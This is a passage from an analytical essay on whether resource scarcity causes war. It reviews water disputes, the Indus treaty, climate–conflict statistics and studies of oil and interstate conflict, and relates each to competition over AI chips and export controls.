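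Deudney also gave three reasons to expect fewer resource wars of any kind. First, states can usually buy what they need, which was much harder in the 1930s, when world trade had collapsed. Second, conquest has become very difficult because populations resist, as France found in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Third, industry can increasingly replace scarce materials with common ones. He treated Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as an exception, in which a state with a very large army attacked one with enormous oil reserves and a tiny army.

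His point about substitutes no longer holds well for some technologies. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), objects that manufacturers cannot easily replace many of the minerals in modern weapons and electronics. AI developers also struggle to replace leading chips, although they can sometimes use a larger number of worse ones. Export controls undermine both his argument from trade and the commercial-peace argument. The burden of ruling a hostile population is still a reason not to invade, whatever the resource.

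Nancy Peluso and Michael Watts, who edited *Violent Environments* (2001), raised a different objection, arguing that Homer-Dixon started his analysis too late. When an elite takes over land and leaves others short, researchers should, in their view, treat the scarcity as a result and ask how the elite gained the power to exclude people. On the Senegal River, this would mean starting with the people who rewrote the land law and asking why nobody could stop them. Peluso and Watts also thought an abundant, valuable resource could be a more useful starting point than a scarce one.

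Both sides restated their positions in 2003 in *Thomas Homer-Dixon, Nancy Peluso, and Michael Watts on Violent Environments*. Homer-Dixon complained that his critics had portrayed him as a determinist, in part by dropping the word "probably" from a forecast they quoted. He had written that scarcity never causes violence by itself, but he insisted that nature can have an influence of its own. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of topsoil that has washed into the sea, which stays lost even if a government reforms its land laws.

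Deligiannis, who had worked with Homer-Dixon, concedes that the Toronto team said too little about how inequality arises. He also warns that Peluso and Watts's approach can lose sight of natural causes. That warning matters little for compute, because no drought or erosion has made AI chips scarce. American controls on high-bandwidth memory created a structural scarcity in China, so an analysis should begin with the governments and companies that decide who may buy.

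### Counting disputes over water

Water allows a better test than most resources because researchers can try to list every dispute over an international river, including the mild ones. The geographer Aaron Wolf found that states fought no wars over water between 1918 and 1994, and only seven skirmishes, including the Senegal River violence of 1989. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the concluding chapter of a book on oil and war, cites his count as a sign that states may be reluctant to fight for resources in general.

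The count still depends on judgements about motive. Israel and Syria exchanged fire in the mid-1960s over Syrian efforts to divert water that fed the Jordan, and they went to war in 1967. Wolf counts the earlier clashes as a water skirmish but does not count the 1967 war as a war over water. Someone who gave the diversion more weight could disagree, but a single disputed war in more than seventy years would still leave water wars very rare.

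Wolf and his colleagues later built a larger dataset, Basins at Risk, which covers dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They scored each event on a scale from −7, for a formal declaration of war over water, to +7, for the voluntary unification of two countries. Of the 1,831 events, 1,228 (about two-thirds) were cooperative, 507 were conflictive and 96 were neutral. Most of the conflictive events were only verbal. They found that tension was most likely when conditions in a basin changed quickly, for example because one country built a dam, and no treaty or joint body existed to handle the change.

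The dataset counts a routine statement of support and an exchange of fire as one event each, so a large majority of cooperative events does not mean that the remaining disputes are harmless. But the dataset does include the peaceful dealings that the Toronto case studies left out, which make up most of its events.

Neither count shows whether sharing a river makes two states more likely to fight. *Shared Rivers and Interstate Conflict* (Toset, Gleditsch and Hegre, 2000) compared pairs of states with and without a common river between 1880 and 1992. It found that a shared river raised the risk of a militarized interstate dispute beyond the risk that neighbours already face. Rivers that ran from one country into the other were most often associated with conflict.

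This result is compatible with Wolf's, because Toset and colleagues counted disputes on any subject between states that share rivers, while Wolf looked for fighting over water. Rivers attract towns, roads and farms, so they may give neighbours more to quarrel over even when nobody is short of water. The comparison is a reason to take the upstream position seriously as a source of friction, but it is not evidence that states go to war to capture water.

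### India suspends the Indus treaty

One of the seven skirmishes Wolf counted was between India and Pakistan in 1948, after authorities on the Indian side shut off canals that watered fields in Pakistan. The two governments signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, with the World Bank's help. It gave India the use of the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, which flow through Indian-controlled territory first. The treaty stayed in force through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, and became a common example of how cooperation over water can outlast hostility.

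On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. India kept the treaty suspended afterwards. In June a court of arbitration ruled that the suspension did not remove its authority over disputes under the treaty, but India refused to recognise the court.

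India said its strikes were a response to the killings, and it used the treaty as a further punishment, so this was not a water war. But the case weakens the view that water agreements are unaffected by other disputes, because an upstream government decided it could set aside its obligations when it wanted to hurt its neighbour.

The episode also doesn't show what Pakistan would do if much less water arrived. India had little storage on the western rivers in 2025, so it could change the timing of the flow but could not hold back most of it for long. To do more, it would have to spend years building dams and canals. Pakistan would see its position getting worse during that time, much like the declining state in Fearon's argument, and might see a reason to act before India finished. It could also decide that living with less water was better than fighting a stronger, nuclear-armed neighbour.

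### From rivers to chips

A government that controls chip exports has power much like an upstream state's. It can reduce a dependent country's supply without using military force, and it can do so in response to an unrelated dispute. As in Copeland's theory, the dependent country may start to worry long before its supply falls.

Homer-Dixon expected the most danger where the downstream country was stronger than the upstream one. Whether competition over compute fits this pattern depends on which country we treat as upstream. China is much stronger than Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, but not stronger than the United States, which writes the most important restrictions. An upstream country usually has both the river and the power to hold it back, whereas the chip factories are in Taiwan and much of the authority over their sales is in the United States. China could therefore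 threaten Taiwan and still leave the American rules in force.

The record of water treaties is harder to apply to chips. India and Pakistan will keep sharing the Indus whatever their governments do, and neither can move its farms to another river system, so each expects to deal with the other for as long as both countries exist. Deudney adds that dams and pipelines are expensive and easy to damage, so states that build them on a shared river have more to lose if they fight.

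Chip buyers and sellers can replace each other more easily than states that share a river can. China is trying to build an industry that can replace foreign suppliers, and an American company that loses Chinese customers can sell to others while chips are short. If both sides expect to need each other less in ten years, they have less reason to negotiate a lasting agreement or to keep one they dislike. Domestic chips would reduce the danger that Copeland describes, but they would also reduce the kind of mutual dependence that has kept states bargaining over rivers.

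## Statistical studies of climate and conflict

The Toronto case studies could not show how much scarcity raises the risk of violence. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure this using weather, because droughts and hot seasons can ruin harvests, recur in many places, and are not caused by the politics of the countries they strike. These conditions are close to ideal for measuring an effect of scarcity, yet researchers using much the same African data disagreed for years about whether there was one.

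### How the studies work

Researchers usually study the effect of climate on conflict with a panel, which follows the same countries or districts over many years, so that they can compare each place with itself. Comparing hot countries with cool ones can't isolate the effect of heat, because hot countries are also poorer and less democratic on average. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) gives the example of Norway and Nigeria, which differ in far too many ways to attribute the difference in civil conflict to climate.

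Suppose researchers record the share of districts with fighting in two invented countries:

| | Highland temperature | Highland districts with fighting | Lowland temperature | Lowland districts with fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 20 °C | 4% | 28 °C | 20% |
| **Year 2** | 20 °C | 6% | 29 °C | 25% |

In year 1, Lowland is 8 degrees hotter than Highland and has 16 points more fighting, but poverty could explain the difference in fighting. Comparing Lowland with itself over time shows a 5-point rise in fighting with one degree of warming. But fighting also rose by 2 points in Highland, where the temperature stayed the same, so something else, such as a rise in food prices, may have affected both countries. Subtracting those 2 points leaves an effect of 3 points per degree.

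With more countries and years, researchers do the same thing by estimating an equation:

conflictᵢₜ = β × climateᵢₜ + μᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the place and t the year. The fixed effect μᵢ is a constant for each place that absorbs whatever doesn't change there, such as its geography or colonial history. θₜ absorbs changes common to all places in a given year, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. β is the effect of climate, which is 3 points per degree in the example.

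Adding other causes of conflict, such as income, to the equation can hide the effect that researchers are looking for. If heat ruins harvests, and the lost income drives men to join rebels, then comparing hot and cool years with the same income leaves out the conflict that heat causes by lowering income. Hsiang and his co-authors call such a variable a "bad control" and exclude results that depend on one.

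The design also reveals little about the effects of living with scarcity for decades. If a country is always short of water, its fixed effect absorbs that shortage, and β measures the effect of an unusual year. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review, reports that most of the literature tests short-term variability of this kind. Export controls on chips are meant to last, so even an accurate estimate of the effect of a bad year would be an imperfect guide to their effects.

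### Hot years and African civil wars

Burke, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*, applied this design to sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 2002. They counted a country as at war in any year when a civil war killed more than 1,000 people in battle, which was true of 11 per cent of country-years. A year 1 °C hotter than usual raised the risk of war by 4.5 percentage points in that year and 0.9 points in the next, a combined increase of about half over the 11 per cent average.

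Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reanalysed the question in 2010 and concluded that climate was a poor predictor of African civil wars. He thought the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, weak economies and the end of the Cold War explained the wars better. According to *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, he criticised Burke's team for leaving out relevant cases in the Sahel, setting the death threshold too high, picking two decades in which warming and conflict happened to coincide, and relying on country fixed effects.

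Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Climate and Civil War*, replied by running the analysis again with different data and definitions. Their results show how much each choice mattered:

| Choice | Effect of 1 °C on the risk of conflict that year (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, 1981–2002 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Updated conflict data and three more countries | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Updated conflict data with Buhaug's climate data | 7.3 | 3.2 |
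| All conflicts with more than 25 deaths a year | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Large wars in 2003–2008, with a third set of climate data | −1.2 | 1.9 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors. The original result is therefore compatible with anything from no effect to nearly 9 points. When small conflicts are included, the range runs from about −6 to +9, which neither establishes an effect nor rules out one as large as the original estimate.

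Much of the disagreement came from treating a result that is not statistically significant as proof of no effect. In a later reanalysis, *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, Solomon Hsiang and Kyle Meng criticized Buhaug for omitting statistical tests or doing them incorrectly. Buhaug replied that their preferred method found no significant effect of temperature in any of the five models they took from him. Both criticisms can be right, because the data are too limited to show either that the effect is real or that the two sides' estimates differ.

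Burke's team have the better argument on method. Dropping the fixed effects, as Buhaug did in his main results, brings back the problem of comparing countries as different as Norway and Nigeria, and controlling for income can hide part of the effect. But Buhaug was right that the finding depends on the period. For 2003–2008 the range runs from about −5 to +2.5 points, which excludes the original estimate. Burke and colleagues accept that the link weakened, and suggest that economic growth, democracy or peacekeeping made African countries less sensitive to heat. That may be true, but we would also expect the link to weaken if the earlier result had been partly a coincidence.

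Findings on rainfall support a theory of scarcity less well than findings on temperature do. If shortages of water and food drive people to fight, dry years should have more conflict. In the 2010 reanalysis, rainfall had no clear effect on large wars, and when small conflicts were included, wetter years had somewhat more conflict. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* reports that low rainfall does not make conflict more likely, while heavy rain makes it less likely, perhaps because it floods roads. So even a firm link between heat and war would not show whether scarcity was the reason.

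### El Niño as an experiment

Every few years, the surface of the tropical Pacific warms in an event called El Niño, and most land in the tropics becomes hotter and drier. La Niña is the opposite, cool phase. Hsiang, Meng and Cane (2011), in *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, treated these swings as a global natural experiment. They divided countries into those whose temperatures follow the Pacific closely and those it barely affects, then counted the new civil conflicts from 1950 to 2004 that caused more than 25 deaths.

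In the strongly affected countries, the annual risk of a new conflict was 3 per cent in La Niña conditions and 6 per cent in El Niño conditions. In the other countries it stayed at 2 per cent. These countries serve as a check, because a worldwide event that coincided with El Niño, such as a jump in oil prices, should have raised the risk there too.

The study covers thousands of country-years, but every country has the same El Niño reading in a given year, so there are only 54 separate readings. To allow for this, Hsiang and colleagues also run the analysis on yearly totals, and the result holds. They estimate that El Niño may have played a part in 21 per cent of civil conflicts in the period. That share depends on using the 3 per cent rate in La Niña years as the baseline. Measured against an average year, the extra conflicts in El Niño years would be partly offset by the lower number in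 La Niña years.

Some of those conflicts might also have started later anyway. The study suggests that about 40 per cent would have, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The effect was strongest in poor countries, which makes the result harder to apply to the rich states that compete for chips.

### Combining the studies

Single studies are this uncertain, so pooling them might give a clearer answer. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Hsiang and colleagues gathered 60 studies and put the modern results on a common scale. The scale measures the percentage change in conflict when the weather departs from a place's own norm by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation. A 10 per cent increase on this scale would raise a 5 per cent risk of conflict to 5.5 per cent.

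The pooled estimate gave more weight to precise results. Suppose one study finds an effect of 10 per cent with a standard error of 2, and another finds 30 per cent with a standard error of 10. The first gets 25 times the weight of the second, so the pooled result is 10.8 per cent rather than the simple average of 20.

Their average was an 11.1 per cent increase in conflict between groups, which includes riots and civil wars, and a 2.3 per cent increase in violence between individuals. In all 27 modern estimates for temperature, hotter conditions were associated with more conflict.

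*One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 colleagues, including Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2014) disputed the pooled analysis. It pointed out that many of the studies used overlapping data. Of 22 studies of modern group conflict, 19 included African countries, so they were not 22 independent pieces of evidence. The pooled analysis also mixed peaceful land invasions with civil wars, and heatwaves with excess rain. It used only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect.

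A repeat of the analysis used only civil conflicts, all the main climate measures in each study, and weather from the previous period instead of the current one. The central estimate fell to 3.5 per cent, with a range of uncertainty wide enough to include large effects in either direction.

In *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that this band shows how much the studies differ, not how uncertain their average is. They use the example of a hundred people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The estimated mean is 50.5 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 45 to 56, even though some of the people are toddlers. After correcting this and what they describe as coding errors, they got these averages from Buhaug's own selection of studies:

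- 3.9 per cent for the previous period's weather, with a standard error of 1.7.
- 10.0 per cent for the current period's weather, with a standard error of 1.8.
- 4.1 per cent for both periods together, with a standard error of 1.7.

They are right about the confidence interval, and their average for civil conflict is clearly above zero. But the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than the tone of their exchange suggests. Using the same studies and the previous period's weather, one side gets 3.5 per cent and the other 3.9. Using the current period's weather instead more than doubles the estimate, and no theory firmly establishes which period is correct.

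A government can also use the band that Buhaug's group drew to judge what to expect in its own country rather than on average. In the 2013 analysis itself, the middle 90 per cent of effects on group conflict ranged from −5 to 32 per cent. The effects vary so much that the average of 11 per cent is a rather poor guide to the effect in a particular country.

Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding error and stood by the rest of the criticism.

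### Missing results and missing places

A pool of studies can also mislead because of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If heat had no effect on conflict and 100 teams tested for one, about five would find a statistically significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If journals published only those five, a meta-analysis would show a convincing effect.

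Hsiang and colleagues tried to limit publication bias by including unpublished working papers. They also checked whether larger samples gave statistically stronger results, as they should if an effect is real. In their 2014 reply, they added imaginary studies to the pool, each a copy of the one that disagreed most with their average. They had to add more than 80 copies to the 21 real studies before the effect on group conflict stopped being statistically significant.

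That is good evidence that they had not simply overlooked contrary studies. It doesn't address the choice of the strongest climate measure within each study, because adding studies doesn't change the original numbers.

Pooling studies also cannot correct mistakes within them. *A multilevel Bayesian approach to climate-fueled migration and conflict* re-examines a widely cited paper that linked unusual heat to violence in Somalia. The published estimate was 0.71 with a standard error of 0.25, but the corrected standard error is 0.37, so the estimate just misses the usual threshold for significance. In models suited to counts of violent events, the effect is close to zero. A larger meta-analysis by Burke and co-authors in 2024 covers 80 studies and again finds that temperature affects both group conflict and personal violence, according to their summary in *Climate change and conflict* (World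 Commerce Review). It is more persuasive than the 2013 version only to the extent that the added studies are independent and sound.

*Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, a 2018 review by Adams, Ide and colleagues, found that researchers concentrate on places that are easy to study. Studies of a few cases mostly choose countries that already have violence, rather than those most exposed to climate risk. Gleditsch found the same fault in the Toronto project's choice of cases. Adams and her co-authors conclude that this sampling makes the literature overstate the link between climate and conflict, and leaves researchers unable to explain why most places under climatic stress stay peaceful.

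Panels that cover every country in a region avoid the worst of this, but the choice of region still matters. Burke's team wrote in 2010 that country data seem to show little effect of climate on civil wars outside Africa. The El Niño study, however, finds an effect outside Africa about as large as the one in its full sample.

For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts, including Burke, Buhaug and Fearon. All agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They ranked climate's influence well below that of poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence.

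These are the experts' judgements, based on the same disputed studies. Still, their agreement that climate has some effect and that other causes matter much more is informative, because they had spent years attacking one another's statistics. If they are right, an analyst trying to predict civil war would learn more from a country's government and economy than from its weather.

### Disputes between states

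Almost all of this research concerns civil conflict. The usual explanation for the link between climate and conflict is that lost farm income helps rebels recruit, which has no obvious equivalent for a government deciding whether to attack another country.

The few studies of conflict between states have different results. In *Could climate change precipitate peace?* (2012), Gartzke found that states fought one another less as the world warmed. He attributed this to industrialisation, which warmed the planet and also gave states less reason to fight, rather than to the heat itself. A correlation between two long trends can therefore mislead, because both may have the same cause.

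*Trends and triggers redux* (Devlin and Hendrix, 2014) compared pairs of states and found more militarized interstate disputes where rainfall varied more over the long run. But pairs had fewer disputes in years when both states had less rain than usual. One possible reason is that governments with a crisis at home have less money and attention for disputes abroad.

If that pattern carried over to compute, a chip shortage that hurt every state might make them less likely to fight. Export controls are different because they hurt one side on purpose, and researchers can't use rainfall to study that kind of harm because nobody can withhold rain.

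### What a study of compute would lack

The first problem in repeating these studies for compute would be the small number of countries that have much of it. The climate studies track dozens of broadly similar countries over time, and some divide them into hundreds of districts. The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so most of the variation that matters lies within a single pair of rivals. A fixed effect for that pair would control for its long hostility, but there would be few other pairs to compare it with.

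Shocks to compute access that are unrelated to other causes of conflict would also be hard to find. Export controls are the largest change in access, but the United States imposes them on states it already sees as rivals. If a military dispute followed new controls, growing hostility might have caused both. Fixed effects could not solve this problem, because they remove only differences that stay constant, and hostility changes from year to year.

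An earthquake that stopped TSMC's fabs would be a better experiment. Researchers could copy the El Niño study and compare states that depend heavily on imported chips with states that don't. But it would hit all buyers at once and count as one event. The El Niño study had 54 years of readings, and critics could still dispute the link between climate and war.

The largest gap is in the outcome, because no state has yet fought a war over compute. This peaceful record can't rule out even a high risk of war. Suppose ten pairs of states have been rivals over compute since October 2022, when the United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips. That gives 40 pair-years without a war. If each pair had a 7 per cent chance of war every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, a given pair would be more likely than not to fight within a decade.

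Measuring a change in the risk would take far longer. Suppose a cutoff doubled the yearly chance of war from 1 to 2 per cent. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 2,400 pair-years with a cutoff and another 2,400 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With ten pairs of rivals, collecting that much data would take 480 years.

Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as retaliatory export bans, cyberattacks or naval incidents near Taiwan. Knowing whether chip restrictions make these events more common would be useful, but counting them would change the question being studied, as happened when Burke's team lowered their threshold from 1,000 deaths to 25. A government may respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports because it wants to avoid a war, so a rise in such measures would not necessarily mean that war was more likely.

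## Statistical studies of oil and conflict between states

Most of the climate studies deal with civil wars, but research on oil looks directly at conflict between states. The clearest pattern in the data is that countries that depend on oil exports start more disputes than others do. If scarcity makes states fight, countries short of oil should instead attack countries that have it, but the evidence that other states single out oil exporters for attack is weaker and depends on where the exporters' oil is located.

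### Exporters as attackers and as targets

De Soysa and colleagues studied pairs of states from 1946 to 1999. They treated each pair as two observations a year, so Iran and Iraq in 1980 appear once as a possible Iranian attack on Iraq and once as the reverse. This gave them about 800,000 observations and let them separate attackers from targets. They counted a state as an oil exporter if oil brought in at least a third of its export revenue. They then estimated how being an oil exporter changed the odds of a militarized interstate dispute, holding constant military capabilities, alliances, distance, democracy and trade.

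The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. A ratio of 1 means that exporters have the same odds as other states.

| Outcome | Exporter as attacker | Exporter as target |
|---|---|---|
| Any militarized dispute | 1.48 (1.14–1.92) | 1.10 (0.78–1.54) |
| Dispute with battle deaths | 0.79 (0.52–1.18) | 0.71 (0.44–1.15) |
| War | 0.72 (0.45–1.16) | 0.23 (0.10–0.52) |
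| War, with no separate term for pairs of exporters | 1.04 (0.65–1.66) | 0.59 (0.29–1.21) |

Oil exporters had about 48 per cent higher odds of starting a dispute, but showed no such excess for disputes that killed anyone. They were not clearly more or less likely than other states to be the targets of ordinary disputes. De Soysa and colleagues take that as evidence against the popular view that oil invites attack. The evidence is fairly weak, because the range of plausible estimates includes 54 per cent higher odds of being targeted, which would be a larger effect than the one for starting disputes.

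Their claim that exporters are less often the targets of wars also depends on including a separate term in the equation for pairs in which both states export oil. When they drop that term, the range includes 1.

De Soysa and colleagues conclude that two exporters are less likely to fight a war than two states without oil, but their coefficients imply the opposite. The three that apply to a pair of exporters add up to −0.322 − 1.485 + 2.375 = 0.568, which implies odds of war about 1.8 times as high. The published standard errors are not enough to determine whether this difference is statistically significant. Iraq may also account for much of it, because it attacked two other exporters, Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990.

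### From relative to absolute risk

The 48 per cent increase applies to a very small risk. Suppose the chance that one state starts a dispute with one particular other state is 0.05 per cent a year, or 1 in 2,000. This figure is invented, but it is of the right order of magnitude, since the graph of estimated probabilities for disputes stops at 0.15 per cent. If the first state is an oil exporter, the chance rises to about 0.074 per cent, or 1 in 1,350. Over fifty years, the chance that it starts at least one dispute with the other state rises from about 2.5 to 3.6 per cent.

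These are averages over all pairs of states, including ones like Gabon and Nepal that have hardly any means of fighting each other. The effect is easier to see by adding up one country's disputes with all others. With 150 possible targets, a state without oil would start a dispute about once every 13 years, and an exporter about once every 9 years.

Wars are much rarer, and the equivalent graph for them stops at 0.015 per cent. At an assumed 0.005 per cent a year for each pair of states, a state with 150 possible targets would start a war about once in 133 years. Estimates of what leads to war therefore depend mostly on a few dozen wars, which is why adding one term to an equation can change the result so much.

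### Protection and its limits

De Soysa and colleagues attribute the small disputes to moral hazard, meaning that importers' protection lets oil states take more risks. In their model, an exporter with radical aims decides whether to attack another country, and a powerful importer decides whether to stop it. The importer intervenes if it buys little oil from the attacker, because it has little to lose, while an exporter that sells a lot of oil doesn't attack, because fighting would interrupt its sales. With the values they use in their graphs and the most radical exporter the model allows, attacks happen only when the volume of trade is between about 0.53 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

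The finding about small disputes fits this model but doesn't test it, because none of the equations includes a measure of protection. A separate analysis, which comes closer to a test, finds that the United States and other major powers were less likely to become rivals of oil exporters than of other states, even though exporters voted less like them in the United Nations. The estimate for the United States is too extreme to take literally, since it would make rivalries with oil exporters hundreds of thousands of times less likely. Estimates that extreme usually occur when the data contain almost no such rivalries.

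The American attack on Venezuela on 3 January 2026 is hard to explain as protection. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University who studies oil and war, argues in *Trump made a clear choice* (Good Authority, 2026) that the attack was openly motivated by a desire to seize Venezuelan oil assets. He contrasts it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which the United States left the oil under Iraqi control.

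Part of the theory does leave room for such an attack. De Soysa and colleagues let the importer replace an exporter's leader with a friendlier one, at the price of a war and a temporary loss of oil. The importer does so when the war costs less than

(1 − x_c)² − (1 − x_e)² − qvz

Here x_c and x_e are the distances of the challenger's and the current leader's policies from what the importer wants, q is the volume of trade, v is the value of each unit of oil to the importer, and z is the share of trade lost during the fighting. With a moderate challenger (x_c = 0.33), a radical leader (x_e = 0.9), v = 1 and z = 0.5, the importer will accept a war cost of only 0.04 when trade is 0.8, but 0.39, almost ten times as much, when trade is 0.1.

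Venezuela supplied 11 per cent of American oil imports when de Soysa and colleagues wrote in 2011, and sanctions later cut that trade sharply. On this account, the sanctions also removed a reason for American restraint. But in the model, the policies of the exporter's leader provoke the importer, so the model would not explain an attack meant to take the oil itself.

### Where the oil lies

Classifying whole countries as exporters ignores the location of their oil, which matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to capture it. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, collected data on how far oilfields lie from the borders between countries.

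An example with invented numbers illustrates this reasoning. Country B has an oilfield worth 100, country A has none, and a war between them could move the border either way. If the field is 20 kilometres from the border, it has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in A. If it is 300 kilometres away, the chance is 5 per cent. A can expect to gain 40 in the first case and 5 in the second, so if war costs it 20, it attacks only in the first.

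Now suppose A has an equally valuable field of its own. If both fields are 20 kilometres from the border, A stands to lose as much as it gains and has no reason to attack. If B's field is 20 kilometres away and A's is 300, A expects to gain 40 and lose 5, so it attacks. Conflict should therefore be more likely when at least one country has oil and when that oil is near the border. If both have oil, conflict should be more likely when one country's fields are much nearer the border than the other's.

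Caselli and colleagues tested these predictions on conflicts since the Second World War. They found that both the presence of oil and its location significantly predicted conflict, and they describe the effects as quantitatively important. This is the best statistical support for the idea that states fight to capture oil, because distance from the border would probably not matter so much if oil affected conflict only through the money it brings in.

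It is also compatible with the finding that exporters are not attacked more often on average. Most exporters' fields may be too far from a hostile border to attract an attack, and an average over all exporters would hide the higher risk to the few whose fields are close to one. The two studies also cover different events, since Caselli and colleagues predict conflict between two countries regardless of which one starts it, rather than only attacks on exporters.

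A later chapter by Morelli and Rohner (2023), in *Natural resources and conflict*, considers mismatches between military power and wealth as well as geography. When the side with the stronger army holds the smaller share of the wealth, it has a reason to demand a new division, although Fearon would still ask why the two sides could not agree on one without a war.

### Oil money and aggressive leaders

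Colgan used statistics to study how oil affects the country that owns it. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), he found that oil states were especially prone to start disputes when revolutionary governments led them. He developed the argument in his book *Petro-Aggression* (2013).

According to this argument, revolutions tend to bring to power leaders who are willing to take risks and want to overturn existing arrangements. In most countries, such leaders still have to worry about losing office if a war fails. Oil revenue weakens this restraint, because a leader can use it to reward supporters and pay for repression without taxing the population. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, fought repeatedly in Chad, lost badly in 1987 and ruled Libya for another 24 years.

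Oil also gives governments a reason to avoid war, since fighting can stop exports. Colgan therefore does not expect every oil state to be aggressive, and a cautious monarchy such as Saudi Arabia fits his theory as well as Gaddafi's Libya does. His explanation competes with moral hazard, under which importers' protection should embolden cautious and revolutionary governments alike. If Colgan is right, the 48 per cent average combines a few very aggressive governments with many ordinary ones. De Soysa and colleagues' results cannot show which explanation is correct, because their equations do not distinguish revolutionary governments from others.

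Oil prices offer another way to test the role of money. In *Oil prices and interstate conflict* (2017), Cullen Hendrix found that higher prices went with more disputes among oil exporters but not among other states. Most exporters have little control over the world price, so the price is a cleaner measure of windfall income than a country's total oil revenue. But wars in oil regions also raise prices, as the Iran–Iraq War did, so some of the correlation may reflect the effect of conflict on prices. Like the work on El Niño, the study also covers many countries but few separate shocks, because all exporters face roughly the same price in a given year.

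Colgan and Hendrix both describe an effect of abundance, in which exporters start disputes because they have a lot of oil money rather than because oil is running out. High prices often accompany scarcity, so Hendrix's result could be misread as evidence that shortages make buyers aggressive, but in his account it is the sellers who become more aggressive.

### Eight ways oil can lead to war

Seizing oilfields is only one of eight mechanisms that Colgan lists in *Fueling the Fire* (2013), an article in the journal *International Security*:

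- **Resource wars:** a state tries to take oil reserves by force.
- **Petro-aggression:** oil income shields an aggressive leader from domestic opposition.
- **Spillover from civil war:** fighting inside an oil state draws in other countries.
- **Money for insurgents:** an oil state pays armed groups abroad, as Iran pays Hezbollah.
- **Market domination:** states fight to stop a rival from controlling too much of the supply.
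- **Transit routes:** states clash over shipping lanes and pipelines.
- **Grievances:** the presence of foreign oil workers helps extremist groups to recruit.
- **Obstacles to cooperation:** an importer courts an oil state and so blocks joint action on a security problem.

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one war. Saddam Hussein, whom oil income had helped keep in power, invaded Kuwait to take its oilfields. The American response in 1991 falls mainly under market domination. Colgan writes in Good Authority that the United States wanted to prevent Saddam from controlling enough oil to manipulate world prices, not to take Iraqi oil for American companies.

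A positive coefficient for oil in a regression could come from any of the eight mechanisms on the list, so it does not show that states were fighting over the oil. The list also makes it easier to call a war oil-related, because many more wars will fit at least one of eight mechanisms than would fit any single one.

### Does the oil cause the disputes?

Unlike rainfall, oil exploration depends on decisions that the risk of conflict can influence. If companies avoid borders where fighting seems likely, the most dangerous places will have few known oilfields, and the statistics will understate oil's effect on conflict. If governments drill in disputed areas to strengthen their claims, the statistics will overstate it. In May 2014, China moved a drilling rig into waters near the Paracel Islands that Vietnam also claims, and ships from the two countries rammed each other for weeks. A dataset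 would record a clash near a possible oil deposit, although the two governments had disputed the islands for decades.

Caselli and colleagues compare oilfields near borders with more distant ones, which addresses the objection that oil states are more quarrelsome in general. But this comparison cannot by itself show that oil made a particular piece of land worth fighting for, because states also value land near borders for other reasons, including its population, ports and history. Stronger evidence would come from pairs of countries with an unchanged border, where disputes increased only after prospectors found oil nearby.

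De Soysa and colleagues also tested whether hostility between Arab oil states and Israel accounted for their results. Allowing for those pairs of states did not weaken the results, and in some versions it strengthened them. They also tried measuring energy income as a share of the economy, accounting for civil wars, and leaving out the years after the Cold War, and report that the main findings held. These checks make it less likely that one odd measure or one regional conflict produced the pattern. They don't address exploration, and the study doesn't distinguish exporters with oil on a contested border from those with oil far from any border.

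### What could apply to compute

The findings on location seem to fit Taiwan. Its fabs are asymmetrically located, close to China and far from the United States, its main protector. There is also a mismatch of power, because China has the stronger army but cannot buy the best chips the fabs produce. But an oilfield near a border is tempting because an army can take it with a short advance and then stop, whereas China would probably have to conquer the island to hold the fabs. Being close does make it easier for China to blockade Taiwan or fire missiles at it, so the geography helps China cut off the supply of chips more than it helps China capture the fabs.

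Capture also depends on the asset staying in place and working for a new owner. De Soysa and colleagues note that trade does more to discourage war when goods need skilled labour and knowledge, and that this protection is weaker for oil, which is fixed in place and needs little processing to be valuable. Chips require highly specialised skills and knowledge, as well as extensive processing. Their production can also move, as it has with TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The border-distance results are therefore a poor basis for predicting an attack to capture fabs, and will become a worse one if more production moves elsewhere.

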